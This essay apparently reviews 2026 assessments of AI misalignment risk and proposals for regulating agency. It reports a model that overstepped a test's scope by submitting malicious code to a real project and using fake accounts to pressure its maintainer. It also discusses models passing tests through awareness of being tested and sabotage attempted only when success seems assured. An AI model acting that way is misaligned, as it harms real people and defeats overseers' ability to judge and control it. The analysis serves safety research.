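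In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

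In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out whether the model did this only because it thought no real people were involved. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test didn't lower the rate of attacks, and that its faulty justifications never pointed toward the target being real.

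Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because if the belief that nobody was real had caused the attacks, evidence against it should have reduced them. The replays were simulations, so the model's suspicion was correct there, even if its reasons were bad. But the model also attacked in July, when the maintainer was real.

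Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the test from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Improved training and awareness of being tested are both possible reasons, and we would expect a low rate of attacks from either.

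Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, which would make r small. But a system might also hold back for other reasons. AISI looked for research sabotage by three Anthropic models and found no attempts, but warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when they were confident of success. Such a model could pass even a perfectly realistic test if it wasn't confident that sabotage would succeed.

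### Low risk because of limited ability

If we can't establish what a system would do, we might still be able to show that it couldn't do much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly takes this approach. Its argument about misalignment starts with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, explains this term as the ability to undermine oversight.

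In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training were working. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

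By this judgement, the models are closer to the chess program than to the firm that moves its profits, at least for catastrophic harm. The AISI incident shows that a model can ignore the limits of a test without being able to defeat the people running it, who noticed the data transfers.

A finding of low risk that depends on models' limited abilities has to be rechecked as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, this time from AI that automates AI research. But METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

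If models become capable enough to evade oversight, evaluators have little other evidence to rely on. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

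### Rules based on measured agency

Some researchers want regulators to measure and limit agency itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) divides agency into three parts. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance. *Goal persistence* is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approaches fail.

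They propose to read each part from a language model's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to estimate how strongly a property is present. A second probe would supply a direction v in which to push the activity h:

h ← h + α · v

A controller would adjust α until the first probe's reading reached a chosen level, so an operator could raise or lower the system's persistence. Boddy and Joseph expect this method to be harder to deceive than a check on the model's outputs, but they have not yet shown that it works.

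Regulators could use the readings in four ways:

- They could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, to check that a system stays controllable and within its permitted level under adversarial conditions.
- They could set lower limits for sensitive uses than for harmless ones.
- They could require insurance, with higher premiums for systems with more agency.
- They could set a ceiling that no developer may exceed.

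Boddy and Joseph separate agency from intelligence because most existing tests of AI agents mix the two. This makes the concept clearer but makes agency scores less useful for judging whether a system could evade oversight. A program that sorts email and a program that finds flaws in security software could have the same score, though only the second would have much chance of getting out of a sealed network. METR's judgement about Anthropic's models depended mainly on capability, which the score leaves out. Limits that vary with a system's use would help, but a regulator would still need to measure capability.

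Goal persistence is the part most relevant to evasion. Boddy and Joseph suggest high persistence for agents that run critical infrastructure, so that they are reliable. A system that runs a waterworks should keep the water flowing when a pump fails, but stop when the operator tells it to. A high score for overcoming obstacles is therefore reassuring only if the operator's orders don't count as obstacles. The crash tests would check this directly, which makes them the most promising part of the proposal.

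A limit on each system could also miss what groups of systems do together. A thousand agents might each stay below the limit while passing work to one another, and the probe would have no single set of internal activity to measure.

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) propose that regulators track the relationship between people and a system, not just the system's agency. They ask who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without intervention, and who is responsible for the results. For example, an algorithm that flags suspicious payments for a person to review has little authority. If a bank lets the same algorithm refuse payments by itself, the algorithm needs stronger safeguards, even though its internal workings are unchanged. Authority can also shift without anyone deciding it should, as when doctors get used to a program's advice and rarely overrule it.

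Engin and Hand still want categories, but with boundaries that regulators can move. Doctors similarly classify people as overweight or obese by setting thresholds on body mass index, a continuous measure. One important threshold for AI is the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Engin and Hand recognise that changing the rules too often would leave companies unsure what to do. Their approach suits oversight better than a single score for agency, because how hard a system is to stop depends partly on what people have handed over to it.

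### Losing control without an adversary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could hand over a great deal of power without any system trying to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions will need people less, and people will have less to bargain with.

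Countries that live off oil offer a partial precedent. A government that gets most of its money from oil has less reason to listen to taxpayers than one that depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues add that the effects can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which can make it easier to replace more workers. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps slower, more expensive human staff may lose its customers.

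This could happen without any single system evading oversight. Every AI model involved could do what its operator asked and pass every test for dangerous behaviour. Someone looking for a hidden agent would find only firms, governments and customers following their own interests, as in a market where a price cap causes queues. A government can abolish the cap when it sees the queues, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that with AI, people could lose the power to reverse course.

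The argument describes a possible chain of events but doesn't show how likely it is. People might keep their influence by owning the companies that use AI, or by instructing AI systems to defend their interests. Voters might also restrict automation before they lose the power to do so. But ownership and voting rights are only as strong as the courts and governments that enforce them, and those institutions could also come to depend less on people. To tell whether people were losing influence, overseers would have to measure that influence directly, for example by recording how often people still overrule automated decisions and whether anything changes when they do.
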